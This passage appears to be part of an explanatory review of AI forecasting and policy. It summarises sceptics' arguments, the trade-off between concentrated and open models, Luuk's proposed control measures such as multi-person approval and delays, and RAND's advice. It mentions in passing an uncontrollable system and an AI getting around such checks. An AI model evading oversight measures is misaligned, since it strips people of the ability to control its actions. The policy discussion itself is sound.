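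Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a similar point about sceptical arguments in general. Williams finds many of them persuasive, but thinks they show at most that AI will change the world more slowly and less dramatically than its most excited forecasters expect, not that those forecasters are wrong about the direction of change. Williams also warns against relying on sceptics' predictions about timing. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025.

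Some policies that would prepare society for fast AI progress conflict with those that would prepare it for slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power. Making the models widely available would help society defend itself against ordinary misuse, but could release a system that nobody could control. They favour wide availability and stronger defences, which makes sense if they are right that AI will remain controllable. They also support greater transparency, which would help whether progress is fast or slow.

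Luuk recommends limiting what AI systems are allowed to do, for example by requiring several people to approve important actions or someone to turn a physical key. In the digital version of the simulation, compulsory delays cut the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Such checks would help whether AI learned its skills in a laboratory or at work, but only if the AI couldn't get around them. Luuk expects companies to be tempted to remove them because they slow profitable work.

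According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. RAND's proposals include tracking the computing power behind advanced AI at home and abroad, building technology to verify international agreements, and preparing emergency plans. If a shortage of data slowed AI down, governments would have more time for this work, but they would have to begin before they knew whether a slowdown would happen.
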